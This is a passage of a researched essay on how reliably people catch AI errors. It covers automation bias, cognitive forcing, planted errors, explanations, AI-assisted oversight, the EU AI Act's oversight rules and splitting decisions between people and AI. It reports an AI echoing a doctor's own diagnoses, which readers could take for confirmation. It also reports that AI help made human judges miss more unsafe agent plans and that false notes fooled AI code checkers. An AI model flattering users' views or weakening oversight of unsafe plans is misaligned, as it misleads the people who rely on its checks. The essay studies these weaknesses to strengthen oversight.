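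The effect of the West Point cadets' training is harder to judge. They knew more about AI than the public did, but they also changed their answers less often in general. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets did pay more attention to how thoroughly the system had been tested. They switched answers 8.5% of the time when they were told it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, although in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

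The task also determines what people can compare the AI's answer with. The cadets had a guide to the features of each aircraft, and the quiz players could test an answer against the clues in the question. When the two AIs disagreed, teams that used their own knowledge to choose between the answers were right 91% of the time, while those that relied on the AIs' stated confidence were right in only six of 11 cases. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look at the same mammogram again, and neighbouring categories on the scale can be hard to tell apart.

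In the quiz, aircraft and pathology studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did not. The heart-sound trial compared the two procedures directly and found no protective benefit from answering first. Answering first also changes what researchers count, because they can see when someone abandons a right answer and may leave out anyone who was wrong from the start. The mammogram experiment counted every wrong rating as a failure, whether or not the AI had caused it.

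People who answer first can also lose the benefit of a second opinion if they tell the AI what they think. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American doctors in which the AI sometimes saw the doctor's list of three likely diagnoses before giving its own. In an analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

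The AI was wrong in 30% of the main mammogram cases, half of the flawed group's cases in Lahore and about half of the aircraft trials. The radiologists had proportionally fewer errors to find and did worst, which is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, but the studies differ in too many other ways to say that the lower error rate was the cause.

All of these error rates are probably much higher than those of a good AI in routine use, so people who miss many of its errors may still get better results with it than without it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for the usual procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial shows that screening with AI can work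 well even though radiologists in experiments are easily misled, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

### A scientist and a team of agents

When AI agents do many hours of work, there is usually no set of correct answers to check it against. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the errors that someone caught. In three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one scientist worked with a team of AI agents to study tiny crystals using a powerful X-ray source. A lead agent divided the work among others that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced live charts. Afterwards, another AI agent searched the transcripts for corrections and identified who made each error, who caught it and who fixed it.

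Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. The lead agent made about half of the errors and caught nearly as many, including many of its own. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the transcript text but caught agents' errors in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three sessions.

The scientist caught many errors by looking at the results instead of the code. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a chart that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. The setting was correct, but a bug in the program kept it from having any effect. Another agent then fixed the bug. The agents also caught some of the scientist's mistakes, such as a number that was off by a factor of ten.

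The scientist personally fixed only one error in the three sessions. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the person who finds an error also has to repair it, but here the scientist only had to notice that something looked wrong and say so. This could make checking much more useful to people who understand the results but can't write the code. However, they depend on the agents to repair the error properly, so they need to check the results again.

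The transcripts record only the errors that someone noticed, so these figures don't give a detection rate. If the team caught 100 errors and the scientist caught 18 of them, everyone could have missed ten more or 200 more. The study also covers only one scientist, and an AI did most of the labelling. When a person checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events, they confirmed 62% to 86% of them.

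### False citations in court

Court filings have the reverse problem, since the public record contains mostly errors that lawyers failed to catch. The database that Elrod cited listed 239 American cases involving lawyers by February 2026, even though checking should work well here. Looking up a case usually takes minutes, and lawyers already have a duty to make sure their citations are real.

That number shows that a clear duty and a cheap check are not enough to stop every error. It doesn't show that lawyers are bad at finding false citations, because the number of known failures depends on four things:

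$$\text{known failures} = N \times e \times (1-d) \times r$$

Here *N* is the number of filings that lawyers draft with AI, *e* is the share of those drafts with a false citation, *d* is the share of faulty drafts that lawyers catch before filing, and *r* is the share of the rest that become publicly known. In the invented figures below, two very different groups of lawyers have almost the same number of known failures.

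| | Careful lawyers | Careless lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Drafts with a false citation (10%) | 10,000 | 400 |
| Faulty drafts caught before filing | 9,700 (97%) | 100 (25%) |
| Faulty documents filed | 300 | 300 |
| Failures that become known (80%) | 240 | 240 |

A rising count is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may be checking less, more of them may be using AI, or judges and opposing lawyers may be looking harder for false citations. The count could also fall while checking got worse, if AI systems began to produce errors that courts find harder to spot.

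Individual cases give a better idea of where checking fails. The lawyers in the State Farm dispute and in *Fletcher* failed mainly because they did not check, so being better at spotting false citations would not have helped. However, courts mostly write about the worst failures, so these cases may not be typical. A lawyer who checks every citation but misses one altered quotation may never appear in the record.

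A law firm could estimate its detection rate by asking two people to check the same documents separately. Suppose one finds eight false citations and the other finds six, with four on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's eight, which suggests that they find about half of all errors. That would make the total about 12, and the first person found two thirds of them. Together they found ten, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the two checkers tend to miss different errors. If both look up case names but never compare the quotations with the originals, their lists will match closely and the firm will think it has caught nearly everything.

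## What makes checking stronger?

The right way for a firm to strengthen checking depends on which step is failing. People who accept output without checking it need a reason to check. People who check but miss errors need better evidence or an easier way to check, and people who notice an error but don't correct it need a reason to overrule the AI.

A remedy also has to help people tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, not just make them object more often. Suppose a user catches 12 of an AI's 20 errors and wrongly rejects eight of its 80 correct answers. One remedy raises the errors caught to 16 and the wrongful rejections to 10, so the user makes two more correct decisions overall. Another also raises the errors caught to 16 but raises the wrongful rejections to 28, so the user makes 16 fewer. The two remedies would look equally good in an experiment that counted only the errors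 caught.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people put more effort into checking. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

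| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer despite wrong advice, but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. At those rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points. It could still be worthwhile where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary objection.

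Later results are mixed. The heart-sound trial found no benefit from answering first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such procedures most.

The kind of thinking may matter more than the delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's drafts along with its plan for writing them. Before judging a draft, some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Doing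 both didn't help further and may have done harm.

A question about assumptions may help because it points people to a common source of errors in plans, while a 30-second wait leaves them to find it themselves. But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. In the meal experiment, too, people tended to do better with the versions they liked and trusted less. An employer who chose a procedure based on staff preference could therefore easily pick a less effective one.

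### Pay and accountability

Making a correct result worth more to the person checking can also increase effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 114 people to find the exit from large mazes with an AI's help. Each person earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half.

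Beck found that the chance of a bonus made no meaningful difference to how many errors people caught or how accurate they were in the data-labelling experiment, where they checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Half of them could win £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The bonus may have been too small, since a one-in-ten chance of winning it was worth only 7.5 pence on average. But some of the errors would have been hard to find even with a larger bonus. People caught about 82% of misspelled figures and 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Extra effort will usually get someone through a maze eventually, but someone who doesn't understand an accounting rule can study the table for another ten minutes and still miss the error.

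Accountability can make people check more carefully, even without a bonus. In a flight-simulator study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students showed less automation bias. But people in a short experiment know exactly what they are accountable for. The State Farm lawyers were accountable to a court, but each relied on someone else to check.

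### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors as a way to pay for checking, but they may also keep people alert when real errors are rare. Airport X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into some scans of passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the fake. This gives screeners practice and lets managers measure how many fakes the screeners miss. The same could work for AI output. A law firm, for example, could insert false citations into drafts before review, then remove any that the reviewer missed.

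Some laboratory evidence supports planting errors for checkers to find. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people missed fewer rare targets after short training periods with frequent targets and feedback. The benefit lasted into later periods with rare targets and no feedback. They also found that rarity mainly changes how readily people report a target, and has little effect on how well they tell targets from other objects. If planted errors work by making people readier to report errors, they should also produce more false alarms.

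To illustrate this trade-off, suppose the imaginary checker with a *d′* of 3 reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and the employer adds 100 planted errors. The share of wrong outputs rises from 1% to 10%, so the checker objects more readily.

| | Without planted errors | With 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to review | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Real errors caught, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
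| Correct outputs wrongly flagged | 1 | 13 |

Catching three more real errors takes 100 extra reviews and produces 12 extra false alarms. This is worthwhile for the employer if a missed error leads to a court sanction, but not if it leads to a misspelled name. The checker could also do very well on the planted errors and keep missing the real ones if the planted errors were easier to spot.

Planting errors probably works only if people learn that they missed some. In Beck's experiment, the first three AI suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. People who began with three wrong ones were no better at catching later errors, perhaps because they didn't realize those three were wrong and so had no reason to become more careful.

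### Explanations that make checking easier

Designers have long hoped that people would catch more errors if an AI explained its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer law-school admission test questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words from the review.

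Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting its answer. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On these two tasks, the explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. On the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong.

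Bansal and colleagues also tested showing people evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People became less likely to follow the AI in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. Some people may have come to doubt the AI without being able to work out the right answer themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue convincingly that such explanations often fail because checking them can take as much work as doing the task. A person has to read a review to tell whether a few highlighted words represent it fairly, and by then they can judge the review themselves. An explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than either doing the task or checking the answer without it.

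Their maze experiments tested this. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the error by following it.

| What people saw | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route, small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted route, large maze | Lower than with the answer alone |
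| Route as written directions ("left, up, right") | No clear change |
| Highlighted route, large maze, turning blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |

The written directions contained the same route, but they saved little work because people had to trace them step by step. The last result comes from only 15 people, but it isn't surprising, since the change of colour pointed directly to the mistake. In the large mazes, the highlighted route also raised people's overall accuracy. The AI was right four times out of five, so people who had simply rejected more of its suggestions would probably have done worse.

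The mazes were unusually favourable for checking because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. An AI that invents a legal case can also invent a plausible summary of it, so a lawyer can't tell from the summary whether the case exists. A link to the court's own record would help much more.

Newer work also suggests that people need something they can check. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the whole solution. In another experiment, dividing a data analysis into steps and assumptions that people could edit made the results easier to verify and correct.

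People could also use an AI's confidence to decide where to look for errors. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, showing confidence scores helped about as much as showing an explanation. The researchers had first adjusted the scores to match how often the AI was right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable confidence scores are harder to get from language models than from older systems that choose among fixed labels.

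### AI help for human judges

When people can't find an AI's errors on their own, an AI might help them, as in Leike's example of finding bugs in a large program. But in the largest recent test, the help often made people repeat the AI's mistakes.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question without AI help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group as that group's answer.

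Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. But they often failed on different questions. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore be right on 78% of the questions:

$$\underbrace{65.3\%}_{\text{Sonnet right}} + \underbrace{12.7\%}_{\text{people right, Sonnet wrong}} = 78.0\%$$

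The 12.7% is the most people could add by correcting Sonnet's errors. A second AI would add less, because the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than either model's did with the people's.

One kind of help, called Top-N assistance, showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers with a short argument for each. The researchers wanted this to help people recognize when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. They shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people wouldn't simply choose the answer Sonnet rated most likely.

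The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini to divide each question into smaller ones. Gemini answered each part several times, and its confidence was measured by how often those answers agreed. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which people could edit, and left the other parts for people to answer. It then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

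The table converts the results into the number of questions that people got right out of 1,000.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| People shown Sonnet's three answers | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| People alone, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| People given Gemini's subtasks | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

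People's overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the questions that the AI got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. Better accuracy on the questions that the AI got right made up for this. A company that used only people's final answers might not mind, but one that relied on people to correct the AI would lose more than a third of the corrections they could otherwise have made. With Sonnet's help, even a perfect choice between people's answers and Sonnet's would be right on only about 72% of the questions, down from 78%.

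More worryingly, people recognized fewer dangerous plans with AI help. Without it, they recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. They became more accurate on safe plans, so they seem to have become more willing to approve plans in general. An employer who cared much more about stopping dangerous plans than about avoiding delays to safe ones would be better off without the help.

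Neither method worked quite as intended. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred. Both rates are worse than picking at random. People didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so perhaps its argument for that answer was more persuasive, or people tend to make the same mistake.

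Gemini was supposed to leave uncertain parts blank for people to fill in. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts itself and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. People who were meant to contribute their own knowledge mostly reviewed Gemini's answers instead.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. They collected the data in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so each study may have drawn different kinds of people. Some studies also had very few participants. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements on 640 agent plans, compared with 21 who saw Sonnet's answers and 43 who got Gemini's subtasks.

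The two assistants also couldn't search the web, but the versions of the models that the researchers used to judge whether the AI was right could search on two of the eight sets of questions, which contain 39% of all the questions. On one of those sets, which has factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's answers. Poor advice from an assistant without search could explain some of that fall. The researchers also tested each method with only one model, so the experiment can't show whether one method is better.

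The pattern is plausible despite these doubts, because an earlier study found something similar. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier versions of both methods with a different model, GPT-5-mini, on questions where it was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

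Xu and colleagues found that the help did little for people when the AI was wrong, while Shi and colleagues found that people did worse with it. One possible reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues used the help only on questions that people usually got wrong, so there were fewer correct answers it could turn into wrong ones. Their results also covered only 122 questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

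Their results with subtasks were more varied. Dividing up the work raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and 10 points on factual questions, but lowered it by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. It made no difference to detecting deception, where people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The model's subtasks covered the topic of the conversation, such as the gardening advice it contained, and never whether the AI was being deceptive. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini explain how each subtask related to the main question.

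### Choosing between the person and the AI

If help from an AI makes people repeat its mistakes, a system could instead collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and choose one. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing across 260 combinations of questions, models, types of help and measures of confidence. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than always using the answers from whichever was more accurate overall, the people or the AI. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, partly because people were right and the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of their questions.

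The rules failed because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. When one correct and one incorrect answer from Sonnet are picked at random, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the correct one about 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for agreement among the human judges is 64%, and guessing would give 50%. A rule based on these signals will send people some questions that the AI had right and keep some that it had wrong. If the AI is confidently wrong, the question may never reach a person.

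Giving people the AI's evidence without its answer is more promising. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. This saves people the work of searching but still leaves them to judge the evidence themselves. It won't help if the AI selects misleading evidence.

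Checking each claim separately before considering the conclusion may also help. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on AI checkers that looked for security flaws in computer code. The checkers received notes from another program, some of them false. A false assurance that the code contained a safety check made them miss up to 19 percentage points more of the flaws. A false warning that the safety check was missing did no significant harm, because it often led them to look for the check and find it.

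Telling the AI checkers to be sceptical did not reliably help, and the instruction that worked best in early tests failed on new code. When Liu and Gao had a model test each note against the code in a separate step, its accuracy rose by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not fall when the notes were true. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. People may respond differently, but they are also tempted to investigate warnings and accept reassurances.

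### Getting people to overrule the AI

People sometimes don't fully correct an error even when it is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

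| | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the fair mark when 5 was too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Distance from the fair mark when 5 was too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and about 14% without the adjustment. When marks were too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. Labelling work as AI-made therefore won't necessarily make people check it more strictly, and may even make them less likely to correct some of its errors.

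Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers who saw the harsh AI as competent and responsible for its decisions. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. But if some people treat an AI as responsible for its mark, telling them clearly that they are responsible for the final mark might make them more willing to change the AI's.

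An employer might also try to choose better checkers. Confidence with technology doesn't seem to be the right qualification. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who described themselves as good with technology and no clear effect on the others, although the difference between the two groups is uncertain. In Beck's experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

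Sceptics had an advantage in that experiment because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the errors than other people do, but also rejects 5 points more of the correct output. The sceptic would be 3.6 points more accurate than the others if four sevenths of the output were wrong, but more than 4 points less accurate if only 5% were wrong. Employers should therefore test possible checkers on work with a realistic error rate.

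Making errors easier to report, for example by letting checkers flag a problem and leave the correction to someone else, involves a similar trade-off. People in Beck's experiment objected to fewer of the AI's figures if they had to supply the right one, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. Having to find the right answer may have put some people off reporting real errors, but it may also have shown others that the AI had been right.

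## Who should carry the duty to check?

Reviewers control few of the conditions that make checking work. Employers decide how much time reviewers get and what evidence they see, and developers decide whether an AI shows its sources. Yet many laws and workplace rules rely on individual reviewers to catch an AI's errors. Critics think this sets reviewers up to fail and makes bad systems look safe. Defenders reply that a person has to answer for decisions that affect people's lives.

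### The case for a human duty

If a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI's mistake, the applicant needs a person who can explain the decision and change it. Software can't be held accountable as a person can, for example by losing a professional licence or having to apologise in court. If nobody at the bank has a duty to check, the bank can blame the software, while the company that made it blames how the bank used it.

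A reviewer may also know things that the AI doesn't. An AI might recommend stopping a claimant's benefits because she missed an appointment, but an official who phones her could learn that she was in hospital.

People also need a way to appeal. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives people the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the AI researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning human oversight of AI can learn from this law.

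Appeals have an advantage over routine review because they direct reviewers to cases where someone already suspects an error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 40% of the people who got a wrong decision appeal, along with 2% of everyone else. Reviewers then see 39 appeals, of which 20 are justified, so about half the cases they check contain errors, compared with 5% of all decisions. But the other 30 wrong decisions stand, and people don't appeal errors in their favor, such as a loan they should not have received.

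### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns this case into law for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

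Organisations that use the systems have duties too. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those overseers the necessary support.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

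One reason for the delay is that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were unfinished. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

A standard for human oversight will be hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. What it requires on automation bias is awareness, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent the bias. A company could probably show that it had warned its overseers without knowing whether they catch errors.

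Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second person adds little protection if the same lookalikes fool both. The rule also doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone.

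### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm. A government agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and reassure the public that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm then hurts someone, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

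Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it, by showing that using one is appropriate and producing evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish named the problem after a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

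One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, but they were relying on an instrument that didn't show the fault.

Blame can fall unevenly even when an operator is clearly at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

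Defenders of human oversight can reply that reviewers sometimes deserve blame. The State Farm lawyers could have found every false citation within days, and did so once a judge insisted. Accountability also reduced automation bias in the flight-simulator study. Elish chose cases to illustrate a pattern, so we can't tell from them how often operators take blame that belongs to someone else. It seems fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error only if they had the time and evidence to find it. Even then, the company can share the blame.

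Green's proposal faces a different objection, that it holds AI to a standard human officials have never had to meet. If officials make more mistakes alone than with an imperfect AI, waiting for proof of good oversight could leave the public worse off. The proposal works better if the agency has to compare the whole arrangement of officials and AI with what it would replace.

Proving that reviewers catch errors would also take work. Suppose an agency tests its reviewers and they catch 45 of 50 errors. Their true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. But if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the agency needs about 2,500 cases with known answers to find 50 errors. It could plant errors instead, but they might be too easy to catch. For a large welfare agency, the test is a modest expense compared with years of reviewers' salaries, but a small town council might not manage it.

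### Dividing cases between people and AI

An organisation could also stop asking people to check everything. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking experiment to work out which cases people should see. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

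The method depends on a single curve, *V*(*x*), which is how often people are right after they learn that the AI gives a probability of *x*. An AI deciding alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false". To get the most correct answers, the AI should decide whenever

$$\max\{x,\;1-x\} > V(x)$$

and a person should decide the rest. The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each.

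| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right if it decides alone | People right when they see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People could have matched the AI in every row by copying its answer. They did better than the AI when it was uncertain, but worse when it was confident because they gave its predictions too little weight. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

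According to the curve, the AI should decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide everything in between. The researchers tested this policy and four others on new participants, who judged 80,000 statements in total.

| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
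| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

The best policy also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the work. Showing people the AI's probability on their own cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

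The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If that is true, an employer can use one curve to predict the results of policies it has never tried. The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results for all five tested policies, including a simplified one that showed people only three levels of probability. The prediction for people working without the AI's probability was slightly too low, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people.

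These results seem to conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, who gained nothing by choosing between people's answers and an AI's. One likely reason is that Agarwal and colleagues could adjust the AI's probabilities using nearly 42,000 statements with known answers. Few employers have such data, and without it they may send the wrong cases to people.

### Confident errors

Under this policy, nobody reviews the AI's confident errors. Agarwal and colleagues accept this weakness because reviewing those cases made overall accuracy worse. For example, among statements with a probability of 24%, the AI alone would be wrong about 24 times in 100 and people were wrong about 27 times, so people introduced more errors than they fixed.

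The weakness matters more as AI improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used the same curve to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

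People are right on roughly 62% to 69% of the uncertain statements. With GPT-4o, the best division would therefore leave about 24 errors per 100 statements, about eight of them in statements that no person sees. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would leave about 13, eight or nine of them in statements that no person sees, so human review would miss most of the remaining errors however well the reviewers worked. The true number of errors with GPT-5.6 Sol is probably lower, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

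The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are predictions, and nobody has tested them on people. They also give every error equal weight. A hospital that feared missed cancers much more than false alarms would want people to review some cases where the model is confident too, at least if they could catch errors in them.

If the AI gets worse but stays confident, this policy offers no protection in the cases the AI decides alone. The organisation can guard against this by rechecking a random sample of those cases. Suppose it rechecks 100 each month and investigates if it finds ten or more errors. With an error rate of 5%, it would investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 15%, it would have about a 94% chance of noticing in the first month. These figures assume that the recheck finds every error in the sample, so the checkers need good evidence and enough time, which the organisation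 can more easily provide for 100 cases than for all of them.

Checking a sample reveals whether the system has got worse, but it doesn't help most of the people the errors affect, who still need a way to appeal. The GDPR limits decisions made without human involvement, so it may also prevent an organisation from dividing cases like this. Requiring a person to decide every case would lower accuracy by 2.6 points in the experiment and, if the predictions are right, by 3.7 points with the newer model.

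### Who pays when an error gets through

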